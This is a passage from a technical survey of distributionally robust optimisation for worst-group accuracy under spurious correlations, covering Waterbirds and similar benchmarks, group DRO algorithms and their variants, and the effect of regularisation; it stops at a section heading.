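# Distributionally robust optimisation for worst-group accuracy under spurious correlations

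## Spurious correlations, groups and how the harm is measured

A spurious correlation is a link between a label and some other feature that holds in the training data but may not hold when the model is used. A classifier that learns the link can score well on average and still fail on examples where it doesn't hold. Waterbirds, a standard dataset for studying this problem, has 4,795 training images, each showing a waterbird or landbird pasted onto a background of water or land. The largest group, landbirds on land, has 3,498 images, and the smallest, waterbirds on land, has 56. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is a family of training methods aimed at this kind of failure. These methods minimise the model's loss on the worst distribution in a chosen set, whereas ordinary training minimises its average loss on the training data.

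Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of one photo collection and pasting them onto scenes from another. In the training set, they put 95% of the waterbirds on ocean or lake and 95% of the landbirds on forest. In the test set, they split each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds, so the background predicts the kind of bird only in training. They then trained ResNet50, a common image network, in the ordinary way, and it reached 97.3% accuracy on average but 60.0% on its worst group.

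### Why ordinary training leans on the background

Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation (ERM). It looks for the parameters $\theta$ with the smallest average loss over the $n$ training examples:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i))$$

The loss $\ell$ is usually cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true label. This formula does not distinguish the bird from the background. A rule that uses only the background classifies 4,555 of the 4,795 training photographs (95%) correctly. According to Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, an ERM model will prioritise such a feature if it correlates strongly with the label and is relatively easy to learn.

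*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) gives a fairly precise account of what makes a feature easy for a linear classifier. When the classifier can separate the training data perfectly, gradient descent tends towards the max-margin solution, which has the smallest weights that still put every example on the right side by a fixed margin. A feature that varies a lot is easy because it can supply that margin with a small weight.

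Suppose a background feature with values +3 and −3 and a bird feature with values +1 and −1 both match the label on every training image. The smallest weights that give a correct score of 1 are 0.3 for the background and 0.1 for the bird. The background then supplies 0.9 of the score and the bird 0.1, so swapping the background lowers the score to −0.8, which is a wrong answer. Whitening is a linear transformation after which the data vary equally in every direction in which they vary at all. It removes the max-margin solution's preference for high-variance directions, but it doesn't change the classifier in this example because the two features always move together, so the data vary in only one direction.

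The toy case is unrealistically favourable to the theory in one respect, because its background always matches the label during training. In Waterbirds, 240 training images have a background that doesn't match the bird, and a single such image would force the toy model's background weight to zero. A large network can still rely on the background because it can fit each exception using details peculiar to that photograph. The ResNet50 of Sagawa and colleagues classified every training group perfectly but still got 40% of its worst test group wrong. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) similarly objects that the usual models assume both features predict the label perfectly and the spurious one is simpler, and it argues that there is a more fundamental explanation.

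A bias towards simple features can also help. In an experiment with handwritten digits and a spurious pixel, *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares stochastic gradient descent, which has a strong simplicity bias, with Muon, a newer optimiser under which a network learns its features more evenly. Gradient descent did better while the pixel was faint and the digit was the dominant feature, but Muon did better once the pixel was bright enough.

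The damage depends on both the data and the model. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, name three factors: how often the label and attribute occur together, how easily the model can learn the attribute, and how hard the intended task is. *Annotation-Free Group Robustness via Loss-Based Resampling* (2023) varies only the first, using versions of Waterbirds with different correlation strengths. ERM's worst-group accuracy was 84.4% when 70% of backgrounds matched the bird type, 71.3% at 95%, 48.7% at 99% and 30.3% at 100%.

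Low accuracy on a rare group is only indirect evidence that a model relies on the background, since rare groups are hard for other reasons too. Mansouri (2026), in *Fisher-Glass Learning*, tested this dependence directly by keeping the bird and changing the scene behind it. Across five training runs, a small ERM network correctly classified 93.2% of waterbirds moved from one water scene to another, but only 40.6% of the same birds when they were placed on land. The network had scored 92.0% on the original photographs of waterbirds on water, so high accuracy on a group can also result from the shortcut.

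### Groups, average accuracy and worst-group accuracy

Here the background is the *spurious attribute*, a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but may not do so when the model is deployed. A *group* is the set of all examples that share one label $y$ and one value $a$ of the spurious attribute, so two labels and two backgrounds give four groups. The model never receives the group at test time. People use groups to train or evaluate the model, and someone must choose the spurious attribute before the groups can be defined.

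Let $A_g$ be the share of test examples in group $g$ that the model classifies correctly, and $n_g$ the number of training examples in that group. Then

$$\text{average accuracy}=\sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}A_g,\qquad \text{worst-group accuracy}=\min_g A_g .$$

Suppose a Waterbirds classifier has the accuracies in this table. The counts are the real ones, the accuracies are made up.

| Group | Training photographs | Accuracy |
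|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 99% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 90% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 60% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 95% |

The average accuracy is (3,498 × 99 + 184 × 90 + 56 × 60 + 1,057 × 95) / 4,795 = 97.3%. The worst-group accuracy is 60%, for waterbirds on land. If the model got every waterbird on land wrong, the average would still be 96.6%.

Sagawa and colleagues weight the groups in that average by their training shares, as above, because they had rebalanced the test set. The same model would score 90.7% if every test photograph counted equally, and 86% if the four groups had equal weight. Averages from different papers are therefore comparable only if they weight the groups in the same way.

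Worst-group accuracy does not have this problem. Accuracy on any mixture of the groups is a weighted average of the group accuracies, so it cannot fall below the lowest of them. The 60% is therefore a lower bound on accuracy for every mixture, provided that the images within each group stay as they are in the test set.

Worst-group accuracy is noisy, though, because it is measured on one small group. *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) reports 642 waterbirds on land in the test set, which gives a standard error of about 1.9 percentage points at 60% accuracy. A validation set of 1,199 photographs drawn in the training proportions would have about 14 of them, for a standard error of 13 points at the same accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues balanced their validation set as well, and they warn that tuning on a skewed one would be harder and noisier. *Out of Spuriousity* also distinguishes worst-group accuracy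 from *minority-group* accuracy, which is the accuracy on the group with the fewest training examples. The minority group is fixed by the data and is usually also the worst group, but the worst group can differ between models.

Worst-group accuracy also fails to capture false alarms. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Change is Hard* that it amounts to recall, the share of a class's true members with a given attribute that the model finds. Precision, the share of a model's "waterbird" answers that are correct, can fall as recall rises. On land photographs in their training proportions, the model in the table finds about 34 of the 56 waterbirds and wrongly flags about 35 landbirds, a precision of 49%. If a second model reached 90% accuracy on waterbirds on land but fell to 92% on landbirds on land, worst-group accuracy would rise from 60% to 90%, while precision on land would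 fall to 15%. Yang and colleagues found a strong negative relation of this kind across trained models, and they consider it alarming for uses such as medical diagnosis.

### Tail risk and calibration

Accuracy counts a narrow miss and a confident blunder alike. Tail risk does not. The measure used throughout is *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of examples. With the losses sorted from largest to smallest, $\ell_{(1)}\ge\ell_{(2)}\ge\dots$, and $\alpha n$ a whole number,

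$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_{i=1}^{\alpha n}\ell_{(i)} .$$

Some authors index by the complement, so that Mansouri's CVaR at 0.95 averages the worst 5%.

CVaR and worst-group accuracy can rank two models in opposite orders. Suppose two models make all their errors in one group of 100 birds. Model A gets 40 wrong, each time giving the true label a probability of 0.45, a loss of 0.80. Model B gets 20 wrong, each time giving the true label a probability of 0.01, a loss of 4.61. B has the higher worst-group accuracy, 80% against 60%, but its 20 largest losses average 4.61, against 0.80 for A. Something similar happened in one of Mansouri's training sweeps on Waterbirds, where an added penalty lowered a CVaR of the group losses from 0.925 to 0.710 but worst-group accuracy also fell, from 53.2% to 49.9%, though the baseline came from a separate run.

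*Calibration* is agreement between the probability a model states and how often it is right. The usual score is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the $n$ test predictions into $M$ bins $B_1,\dots,B_M$ by confidence, meaning the probability the model gives its chosen label, and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr| .$$

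A classifier can have a low overall ECE and still do badly on one group. If the classifier in the table stated 97% confidence on every photograph, its ECE in the training proportions would be about 0.3 points, but it would be overconfident by 37 points on waterbirds on land. ECE can also change while accuracy stays the same in every group, because dividing all of a network's raw output scores by the same positive number changes its confidences but not its decisions.

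### The general robust problem

DRO replaces the one training distribution with a set of distributions, the *ambiguity set* $\mathcal{Q}$ (many machine-learning papers write "uncertainty set"). The general problem is

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\bigl[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\bigr].$$

The inner maximisation finds the distribution in $\mathcal{Q}$ under which a given model's expected loss is highest, and the outer minimisation chooses the model for which that highest loss is lowest. If $\mathcal{Q}$ contains only the empirical distribution of the training data, the problem reduces to ERM.

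In *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) trace the idea to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a newsvendor who must order stock while knowing only the mean and variance of demand. Early ambiguity sets contained every distribution with given moments, including some very implausible ones. Later work instead used all distributions within some distance, called the *radius*, of the observed data. Shrinking the radius to zero gives ERM.

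Uncertainty sets differ in what they allow to change. The group set allows the proportions of the known groups to vary but keeps the contents of each group fixed. Reweighting sets, such as the KL and chi-square sets and the set behind CVaR, allow the weight of each training example to vary but add no new examples. A Wasserstein set allows the examples to change, for instance by altering the pixels of a photograph, but limits the average distance they move in input space.

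The expected loss under a mixture of groups is a weighted average of the group losses, so the inner maximum over the group set is reached when all the weight is on the worst group. Training on this set, known as group DRO, therefore minimises the largest group loss, the training counterpart of the floor described above. CVaR can also serve as both a measure and a training objective. Kuhn and colleagues explain this with a theorem from mathematical finance, by which each risk measure in a broad class equals a worst-case expectation over a particular set of distributions.

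A broad uncertainty set covers many possible shifts, but Sagawa and colleagues caution that it can produce overly pessimistic models, optimised for distributions that will not occur in practice. They used groups to build prior knowledge of the spurious attribute into the set, which requires someone to label that attribute in the training data.

### Three more standard datasets

CelebA contains celebrity photographs. The task is to classify hair as blond or not, and the spurious attribute is gender. Blond men are the smallest group, with 1,387 of 162,770 training images. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) gives the shares as 44% non-blond women, 41% non-blond men, 14% blond women and 1% blond men. The gender imbalance is mostly among blond people, about fourteen in fifteen of whom are women, while non-blond people split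 almost evenly. *Annotation-Free Group Robustness via Loss-Based Resampling* notes that some of the hair labels are wrong.

Each example in the text dataset MultiNLI is a pair of sentences, and the model must decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Negation words are correlated with contradiction in the crowdsourced training data, so the spurious attribute is whether the second sentence contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". The three labels and two attribute values give six groups. The smallest group has 1,521 of the 206,175 pairs, in which the second sentence contains a negation word and follows from the first.

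CivilComments holds about 450,000 online comments, which a model must classify as toxic or non-toxic. The spurious attribute is the mention of a demographic identity. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets with realistic distribution shifts, combines each of eight identities (male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White) with each of the two labels to get 16 groups. In the version that Yang and colleagues use, the smallest group has 1,003 of the 148,304 training comments. The groups overlap because one comment can mention several identities, and a comment that mentions none belongs to no group, so average accuracy is not a weighted sum of the group accuracies. Worst-group accuracy is still the minimum over the 16 groups, and *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) still uses it in that form.

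These datasets are old for machine learning but still in use. *SAGE* (September 2026) reports its method's results on Waterbirds, CelebA and MetaShift, a smaller image dataset.

### Four kinds of shift

A model can fail on a small group without any spurious correlation. Yang and colleagues distinguish four basic kinds of *subpopulation shift*, a change in the proportions of groups between training and use. They treat an input $x$ as a set of core features $x_{\text{core}}$ (the bird) plus an attribute $a$ (the background), and apply Bayes' theorem:

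$$P(y\mid x)=\frac{P(x_{\text{core}}\mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})}\cdot\frac{P(a\mid y,x_{\text{core}})}{P(a\mid x_{\text{core}})}\cdot P(y).$$

The first factor is the legitimate evidence, and it should stay the same in use. The shifts enter through the other two.

- **Spurious correlation** distorts the middle factor, because the attribute carries information about the label in training and none in use. In Waterbirds, 95% of waterbirds and 5% of landbirds have water behind them. A water background therefore multiplies the odds of "waterbird" by 19 in the training set and by 1 in the test set.
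- **Attribute imbalance** affects the same factor in another way. Some value of the attribute is much rarer than the others within a class, so the model has seen few examples of it and is less sure of the label there.
- **Class imbalance** sits in the last factor. Waterbirds has 3,682 landbirds and 1,113 waterbirds in training, which tilts a model towards "landbird" whatever the background.
- **Unseen attributes** (Yang and colleagues say "attribute generalization") are values that occur in use but never in training. In their version of NICO++, a dataset of objects in settings such as grass or dim light, some combinations of object and setting have no training images. No reweighting of the training data can repair this, as there is nothing to put the weight on.

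The distinction affects the choice of method. Yang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 models and found consistent improvements over ERM for spurious correlation and class imbalance, but little improvement for attribute imbalance and none for unseen attributes.

Researchers disagree about how to decide which kind of shift a dataset has. Yang and colleagues measure spurious correlation by the mutual information between attribute and label, which depends only on the data. Bell and colleagues object that the model matters too, because a network given only grey images cannot exploit colour, however well colour predicts the label. Their statistic, $K$, compares an ERM model with one trained on examples weighted inversely to group size. It is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the reweighted model and the ERM model give to the true labels of the worst test group. A high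 $K$ means that the correlation accounts for much of the difficulty.

| Dataset | Kinds of shift, from Yang and colleagues | $K$, from Bell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Spurious correlation, class imbalance | 2.39 |
| Waterbirds | Spurious correlation, attribute imbalance, class imbalance | 1.32 |
| CivilComments | Attribute imbalance, class imbalance | 1.00 |
| MultiNLI | Attribute imbalance | −0.15 |

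The two approaches agree on MultiNLI. Negation does go with contradiction there, but the correlation seems to explain little of the failure on the worst group, which is awkward for a dataset so common in work on spurious correlations. The approaches disagree on CivilComments, possibly because weighting groups inversely to their size also evens out the two labels, so $K$ may partly reflect class imbalance. Computing $K$ for a new dataset takes two training runs and requires reliable group labels, since Bell and colleagues found that noise in the attribute labels degrades it.

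## Group DRO: training on the worst of several known groups

Group DRO assumes that every training example has a group label and that the data in use will be some mixture of the same groups. Let $P_g$ be the distribution of examples within group $g$, and let there be $m$ groups. The ambiguity set then contains every mixture:

$$\mathcal{Q}=\Bigl\{\sum_{g=1}^{m}q_gP_g\ :\ q_g\ge 0,\ \sum_{g=1}^{m}q_g=1\Bigr\}.$$

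The possible weight vectors $q$ form a simplex. With three groups this is a triangle, and each of its corners (vertices) puts all the weight on one group. If $L_g(\theta)$ is the model's expected loss on group $g$, its expected loss under a mixture is $\sum_g q_gL_g(\theta)$. For a fixed model this is linear in $q$, so it peaks at the worst group's vertex, and the search over infinitely many mixtures reduces to a comparison of $m$ numbers:

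$$\min_\theta\max_{q}\sum_{g=1}^{m}q_gL_g(\theta)=\min_\theta\max_{g}L_g(\theta).$$

In training, the average loss over the group's $n_g$ examples is used as an estimate of $L_g$. Suppose a Waterbirds model has losses of 0.1 on landbirds on land, 0.4 on landbirds on water, 1.5 on waterbirds on land and 0.3 on waterbirds on water. The ERM objective is the average of these losses weighted by group size, which is 0.17, and the 56 waterbirds on land contribute about a tenth of it. The group DRO objective is the largest of the four losses, 1.5.

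### The online algorithm

Finding the worst group exactly would take a pass through the whole training set at every step. An earlier algorithm kept running estimates and picked the group with the worst average loss at each iteration, which Sagawa and colleagues found unstable in some settings. Their own algorithm changes the group weights gradually. It starts from some weights $q$ and repeats four operations:

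1. Pick a group $g$ uniformly at random and draw an example $(x,y)$ from it.
2. Multiply $q_g$ by $\exp(\eta_q\,\ell(\theta;(x,y)))$, where $\eta_q$ is the step size for the weights.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Update the model by $\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta_\theta\,q_g\nabla\ell(\theta;(x,y))$.

The second and third operations are a step of *exponentiated-gradient ascent*. The derivative of $\sum_g q_gL_g$ with respect to $q_g$ is $L_g$, so a group with a high loss gains weight. Multiplying instead of adding keeps every weight positive. The last operation is ordinary gradient descent with the loss scaled by the group's weight.

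The table works through one update for all four groups at once, starting from equal weights, with the losses above and $\eta_q=0.5$.

| Group | Loss | $0.25\times e^{0.5\times\text{loss}}$ | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 0.1 | 0.263 | 0.19 |
| Landbirds on water | 0.4 | 0.305 | 0.22 |
| Waterbirds on land | 1.5 | 0.529 | 0.38 |
| Waterbirds on water | 0.3 | 0.290 | 0.21 |

A gradient from a waterbird on land now counts twice as much as one from a landbird on land. If the losses never changed, the worst group's weight would reach 0.87 after five updates and 0.99 after ten. In training, the losses change because the model improves fastest on the heavily weighted groups, until another group becomes the worst.

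With a step size of 0.01, the same update would raise the worst group's weight only from 0.250 to 0.252. A very large step would move almost all the weight to the current worst group at once, much like the earlier greedy algorithm. That may not be a serious problem, because Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift*, computed the worst-case loss slightly differently and found the greedy algorithm about as good as the gradual one.

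In practice, Sagawa and colleagues use small batches of examples and add momentum to the model's updates. Computing the loss and its gradient still takes most of the time, so the time per epoch is within 5% of that for ordinary training.

### Convergence

Let $\bar\theta$ be the average of the model's parameters over $T$ steps, and let $\varepsilon_T$ be the gap between its worst-group loss and the lowest achievable one. Sagawa and colleagues prove that

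$$\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon_T]\le 2m\sqrt{\frac{10\,(B_\Theta^2B_\nabla^2+B_\ell^2\log m)}{T}},$$

where $B_\Theta$ bounds the length of the parameter vector, $B_\nabla$ the length of the loss gradient and $B_\ell$ the loss itself. The proof assumes that the loss is *convex* in the parameters, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never runs below the graph. Logistic regression on fixed features satisfies this, but a ResNet50 does not.

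Halving the error in this bound takes four times as many steps. For a fixed error, the number of steps $T$ grows with the number of groups $m$ as $m^2$, with up to a further factor of $\log m$. Going from 4 groups to 64 therefore multiplies the number of steps the bound requires by between 256 and 768.

In *Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond*, Soma, Gatmiry and Jegelka (2022) attribute much of that inefficiency to drawing the groups uniformly. They instead draw the group from $q$, so that heavily weighted groups come up more often, and then take an unscaled gradient step on the model. In the weight update, they divide the loss by $q_g$ to compensate for groups that rarely come up. The idea comes from multi-armed bandit problems, in which a gambler sees only the payoff of the machine just played.

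Their better variant, GDRO-TINF, has an error of order $\sqrt{(G^2D^2+M^2m)/T}$, where $G$ bounds the gradient, $D$ is the diameter of the parameter set and $M$ bounds the loss. The number of steps needed now grows at most in proportion to $m$, so 64 groups need at most 16 times as many steps as 4 groups. Soma and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can beat this rate by more than a constant factor on every convex problem. *Beyond Minimax Rates in Group Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) improves on the rate for problems that satisfy a sparsity condition.

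Both of their variants converged faster than the algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues when training linear classifiers on census data with six groups and synthetic data with up to 100. On the synthetic data, their advantage in speed grew with the number of groups. There is much less to gain on Waterbirds, which has four groups, because the error bound improves by a factor of order $\sqrt m$ for $m$ groups, which is 2 here.

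None of this covers neural networks, whose losses are not convex. General methods for non-convex robust problems guarantee only a stationary point, where the gradient vanishes but the loss may be far from its minimum. Cao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron*, get further for a single neuron $\sigma(w\cdot x)$ with squared loss, where $\sigma$ is a function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero. Let $w_*$ be the best neuron for the robust problem and OPT its loss on its worst group. Their algorithm finds a $\hat w$ with

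$$\lVert\hat w-w_*\rVert^2\le C\cdot\mathrm{OPT}+\varepsilon,$$

even if the label noise is arbitrary. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of examples it needs grows with the number of groups and the required accuracy as in the convex case. The inputs in every group must have light tails and be well spread in all directions.

A constant factor is the best one can hope for here, because even with one group no polynomial-time algorithm gets arbitrarily close to the optimum. But for a ReLU neuron with standard Gaussian inputs, the formula for the loss guarantee gives more than a trillion times OPT. Cao and colleagues did not try to optimise the constants, and their result is best read as showing that some guarantee is possible without convexity. *A variance reduced framework for (non)smooth nonconvex-nonconcave stochastic minimax problems* (2026) takes a more general approach and includes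 group DRO among its applications, under a condition on how flat the objective can be near its critical points.

### Which groups to define

Group DRO protects only against mixtures of the groups someone has defined. The usual advice is to define a group for each combination of label and suspected spurious attribute. In Waterbirds, if the groups were only the two backgrounds, a rule that predicts "landbird" on land and "waterbird" on water would get 98% of the land group and 85% of the water group right in training, so neither group's accuracy would reveal the shortcut. If the groups were instead the four combinations of bird type and background, the same rule would score 0% on two of them.

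Zhou and colleagues compared two ways of defining the groups on a dataset of about 100,000 tweets, which a model must classify as hateful, abusive, spam or normal, and where dialect is the spurious attribute. Group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 56.0% with 16 groups, one for each pair of dialect and label, but only 35.2% with the four dialects as groups, hardly better than ERM's 34.3%.

Defining groups by combinations of more attributes guards against more shortcuts, but each yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of groups. Sagawa and colleagues tried 64 groups on CelebA, replacing gender with a related attribute, wearing lipstick, and adding four irrelevant ones: eyeglasses, smiling, a double chin and an oval face. Worst-group accuracy on the four original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when training used those groups and 37.8% for ERM. Group DRO evidently still helps when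 the groups are only roughly defined, although the experiment doesn't separate how much the inexact attribute lowered accuracy from how much the extra groups did.

When a group is very small, the result of group DRO depends on a few examples. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) bounds how much the group DRO solution can change when one training example changes, and the bound depends on the size of the smallest group. If $L$ bounds the gradient of a single example's loss, replacing one of the 56 waterbirds on land can change that group's average gradient by up to $2L/56$. The same replacement changes the ERM gradient, which averages over all 4,795 training examples, by at most $2L/4{,}795$, about 86 times less.

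Small groups also tend to have a larger gap between training and test loss. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add a term that shrinks with group size:

$$\min_\theta\max_g\Bigl\{L_g(\theta)+\frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}\Bigr\}.$$

With $C=2$, this adds 0.27 to the loss for waterbirds on land and 0.03 to the loss for landbirds on land, so training continues to put extra weight on waterbirds on land, the small group, after their training loss has fallen to the level of the other groups.

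That correction is wrong if the small group is an oddity, such as an artefact of an automatic grouping method. Soma and colleagues instead cap every group's weight at $1/(pm)$, where $m$ is the number of groups and $p$ is a fraction between 0 and 1. If $pm$ is a whole number $k$, the objective becomes the average loss of the $k$ worst groups. With 64 groups and $p=1/8$, for example, no group can have more than an eighth of the weight, so one strange group can't determine the whole objective. Another option is to merge tiny groups, as Zhou and colleagues did with test groups of fewer than 100 examples when measuring worst-group accuracy in their tweet experiments.

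### When one group is harder than the others

Sometimes one group has a high loss under any model, perhaps because its photographs come from a bad camera. Słowik and Bottou (2022), in *On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing*, warn that plain group DRO then optimises for that group alone, even if a tiny gain there makes performance much worse everywhere else.

They correct for this by subtracting a baseline $r_g$ from each group's loss:

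$$\min_\theta\max_g\bigl\{L_g(\theta)-r_g\bigr\},\qquad r_g=\min_\theta L_g(\theta).$$

The baseline is the lowest loss that the same type of model can reach on that group in isolation, so the objective now measures how much each group loses by sharing a model with the others. (Słowik and Bottou call these baselines "calibration coefficients", but they have nothing to do with the calibration of probabilities.)

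Suppose the baseline losses are 0.88 for a hard group and 0.20 for an easy one. Model A has losses of 0.90 on the hard group and 0.85 on the easy group, while model B has losses of 0.95 and 0.25. Plain group DRO selects A because its worst loss is lower, at 0.90 versus 0.95. Subtracting the baselines gives a worst excess loss of 0.65 for A and 0.07 for B, so the corrected method selects B.

This baseline doesn't work for groups defined by label and attribute, the most common kind in this field. A group such as waterbirds on land contains only one label, so a model trained on it alone can reach a loss of practically zero by always predicting "waterbird". Every $r_g$ is then practically zero and the correction disappears. The method suits groups that contain all the labels, such as hospitals or cameras. For groups defined by label and attribute, the baseline has to come from another source,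 such as a model trained on both kinds of bird against one background.

Słowik and Bottou recommend checking the baselines before training the robust model. If the best achievable performance on some group is unacceptable, group DRO cannot help, and the developer should find out whether the data or the model is at fault. If the baselines are acceptable, the developer puts them into the objective, deploys the resulting system on a trial basis, and looks for an overlooked group among the examples with the lowest accuracy. If there is such a group, the developer repeats the procedure. Choosing the baselines is partly a value judgement, because they determine which fixed mixture of the groups the robust solution corresponds to.

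### When the groups are wrong or uncertain

Group DRO needs group labels for the entire training and validation sets. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) contrasts this requirement with the lighter requirements of last-layer retraining. Developers often have only a rough substitute for group labels, such as the source of each example or the output of a clustering algorithm.

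Zhou and colleagues show how a bad partition can make group DRO fail completely. Adapted to birds, their example has two groups of equal size, each with half its photographs on land and half on water. In the first group, the land photographs show both kinds of bird equally often, but the water photographs show only waterbirds. In the second, the land photographs show only landbirds, and the water photographs show both kinds equally often. If the first group has weight $q$ and the second $1-q$, the share of waterbirds is $0.5+0.5q$ among water photographs and $0.5q$ among land photographs. The difference is 0.5 for every $q$, so no mixture of the groups removes the correlation.

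Their remedy, *group-conditional DRO* (GC-DRO), also reweights the examples within each group. Its ambiguity set contains all distributions $q(g)\,q(x,y\mid g)$ such that

$$q(g)\le\frac{n_g}{\alpha n},\qquad \frac{1}{n}\le q(x,y\mid g)\le\frac{1}{\beta n_g},$$

with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ between 0 and 1. A group's weight can rise to at most $1/\alpha$ times its share of the training data, and an example's weight within its group to at most $1/\beta$ times an equal share. The algorithm sorts each group by loss and raises the weights of the worst examples. It does this only once per epoch, or when worst-group accuracy on the validation set drops, because frequent re-sorting would be slow and unstable. The lower limit of $1/n$ makes the raised fraction smaller in larger groups, where most examples are likely to be easy.

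To test it, Zhou and colleagues split CelebA into two groups with the same defect as in the example. In the first group, none of the men and half of the women were blond; in the second, none of the women and half of the men were. With $\beta=0.1$, GC-DRO raised the weights of about 3% of the first group and 7% of the second. Its worst-group accuracy on the true groups was 82.9%, against 42.9% for group DRO with the gradual algorithm and 40.1% for ERM. Group DRO with the true groups reached 86.1%.

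However, average accuracy fell from 95.8% with group DRO to 89.3% with GC-DRO. The trade-off was worse on the tweets with eight groups from a clustering algorithm, where GC-DRO raised worst-group accuracy from about 34% to 45% but lowered average accuracy from about 80% to 71%. Zhou and colleagues also chose their models by worst-group accuracy over the true groups of the validation set, so GC-DRO still needed correct group labels for validation.

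A different problem arises when the groups are right but an example's membership is unclear, as with a photograph that shows both a lake and its shore. Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, let each example belong to several groups in part. If $\pi_{ig}$ is the estimated probability that example $i$ belongs to group $g$, their method, PG-DRO, solves

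$$\min_\theta\max_g\Bigl\{\frac{1}{\tilde n_g}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\pi_{ig}\,\ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i))+\frac{C}{\sqrt{\tilde n_g}}\Bigr\},\qquad \tilde n_g=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\pi_{ig}.$$

The label is known, so only the attribute is uncertain. A landbird whose background is water with probability 0.7 counts as 0.7 of a landbird on water and 0.3 of a landbird on land. If all the probabilities are 0 or 1, the objective is the same as in group DRO with the size term. Ghosal and Li get the probabilities from a second classifier, which they train on a small set of examples with group labels to recognise the attribute.

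Using the validation set for this purpose, PG-DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.0% on Waterbirds and 90.0% on CelebA. Group DRO, which also had group labels for every training example, reached 90.7% and 88.7%. These differences are within the spread between runs, so the saving in labels matters more than the difference in accuracy. With group labels for only 5% of the validation set (about 60 photographs for Waterbirds and 988 for CelebA), PG-DRO still reached 89.2% and 89.4%.

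GC-DRO and PG-DRO both train a single classifier for all the groups. In 2025, Jeong, Kahng and Kim, in *Multi-Expert Distributionally Robust Optimization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, questioned that too, on the grounds that the best decision rule may differ between groups. Their method, MEDRO, keeps one shared set of features but gives each group its own final layer, or head. Let $R_{ij}$ be the loss of head $i$ on group $j$. With four groups there are 16 such losses, and by the same vertex argument as before, the worst weighting of them puts all its weight on the largest. The objective is therefore

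$$\min_\theta\ \sum_{i=1}^{m}R_{ii}(\theta)+\gamma\max_{i,j}R_{ij}(\theta).$$

The first term keeps each head accurate on its own group, the second penalises the worst combination of head and group, and $\gamma$ sets the balance between them. If a group has only one label, its head could keep the first term low by always predicting that label, so the second term has to prevent this trivial solution. Because the group of a new example is unknown at test time, MEDRO averages the heads' outputs or weights them with a small gating network.

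In experiments with strong regularisation, MEDRO raised worst-group accuracy over group DRO from 85.7% to 89.4% on CelebA and from 84.1% to 86.3% on Waterbirds, though the Waterbirds gain was again within the spread between runs. Across eight datasets, MEDRO averaged 69.5% and group DRO 67.4%. To test whether several heads help merely by acting as an ensemble, Jeong and colleagues also gave group DRO multiple heads, each trained on the usual objective from a different random start. This version averaged 67.8%, which suggests that most of the gain comes from the new objective. MEDRO's lead over other kinds of method was smaller. For example, LISA, which trains on selectively mixed pairs of examples, averaged 69.3%.

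## Regularisation: why a robust objective fails when the network fits every example

Group DRO works through differences in training loss between groups, and a large network can erase those differences by fitting every training example almost perfectly. In this state of *vanishing training loss*, the average loss and the worst-group loss are both close to their minimum. Losses cannot be negative, so if the average loss over all $n$ training examples is $\bar L$, the loss on a group of $n_g$ examples satisfies

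$$L_g\le\frac{n}{n_g}\,\bar L.$$

For the 56 waterbirds on land, $n/n_g$ is about 86. A network with an average training loss of 0.0001 therefore has a loss of at most 0.0086 on that group, and group DRO can lower its objective by at most that amount.

The gradients also shrink as the network fits the training examples. With cross-entropy, the derivative of an example's loss $\ell$ with respect to the score of its true label has size $1-e^{-\ell}$, which is roughly $\ell$ when $\ell$ is small. At a loss of 0.001, it is about 500 times smaller than when the model gives the true label a probability of 0.5. The group weights barely change either, because with a step size of 0.01, a loss of 0.001 multiplies a group's weight by only 1.00001.

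The network can still get new photographs wrong. A group's test loss is its training loss plus a generalisation gap, and that gap can be large for a group with 56 training examples even if the group's training loss is zero. The robust objective contains only the training loss.

### Experiments with standard and strong regularisation

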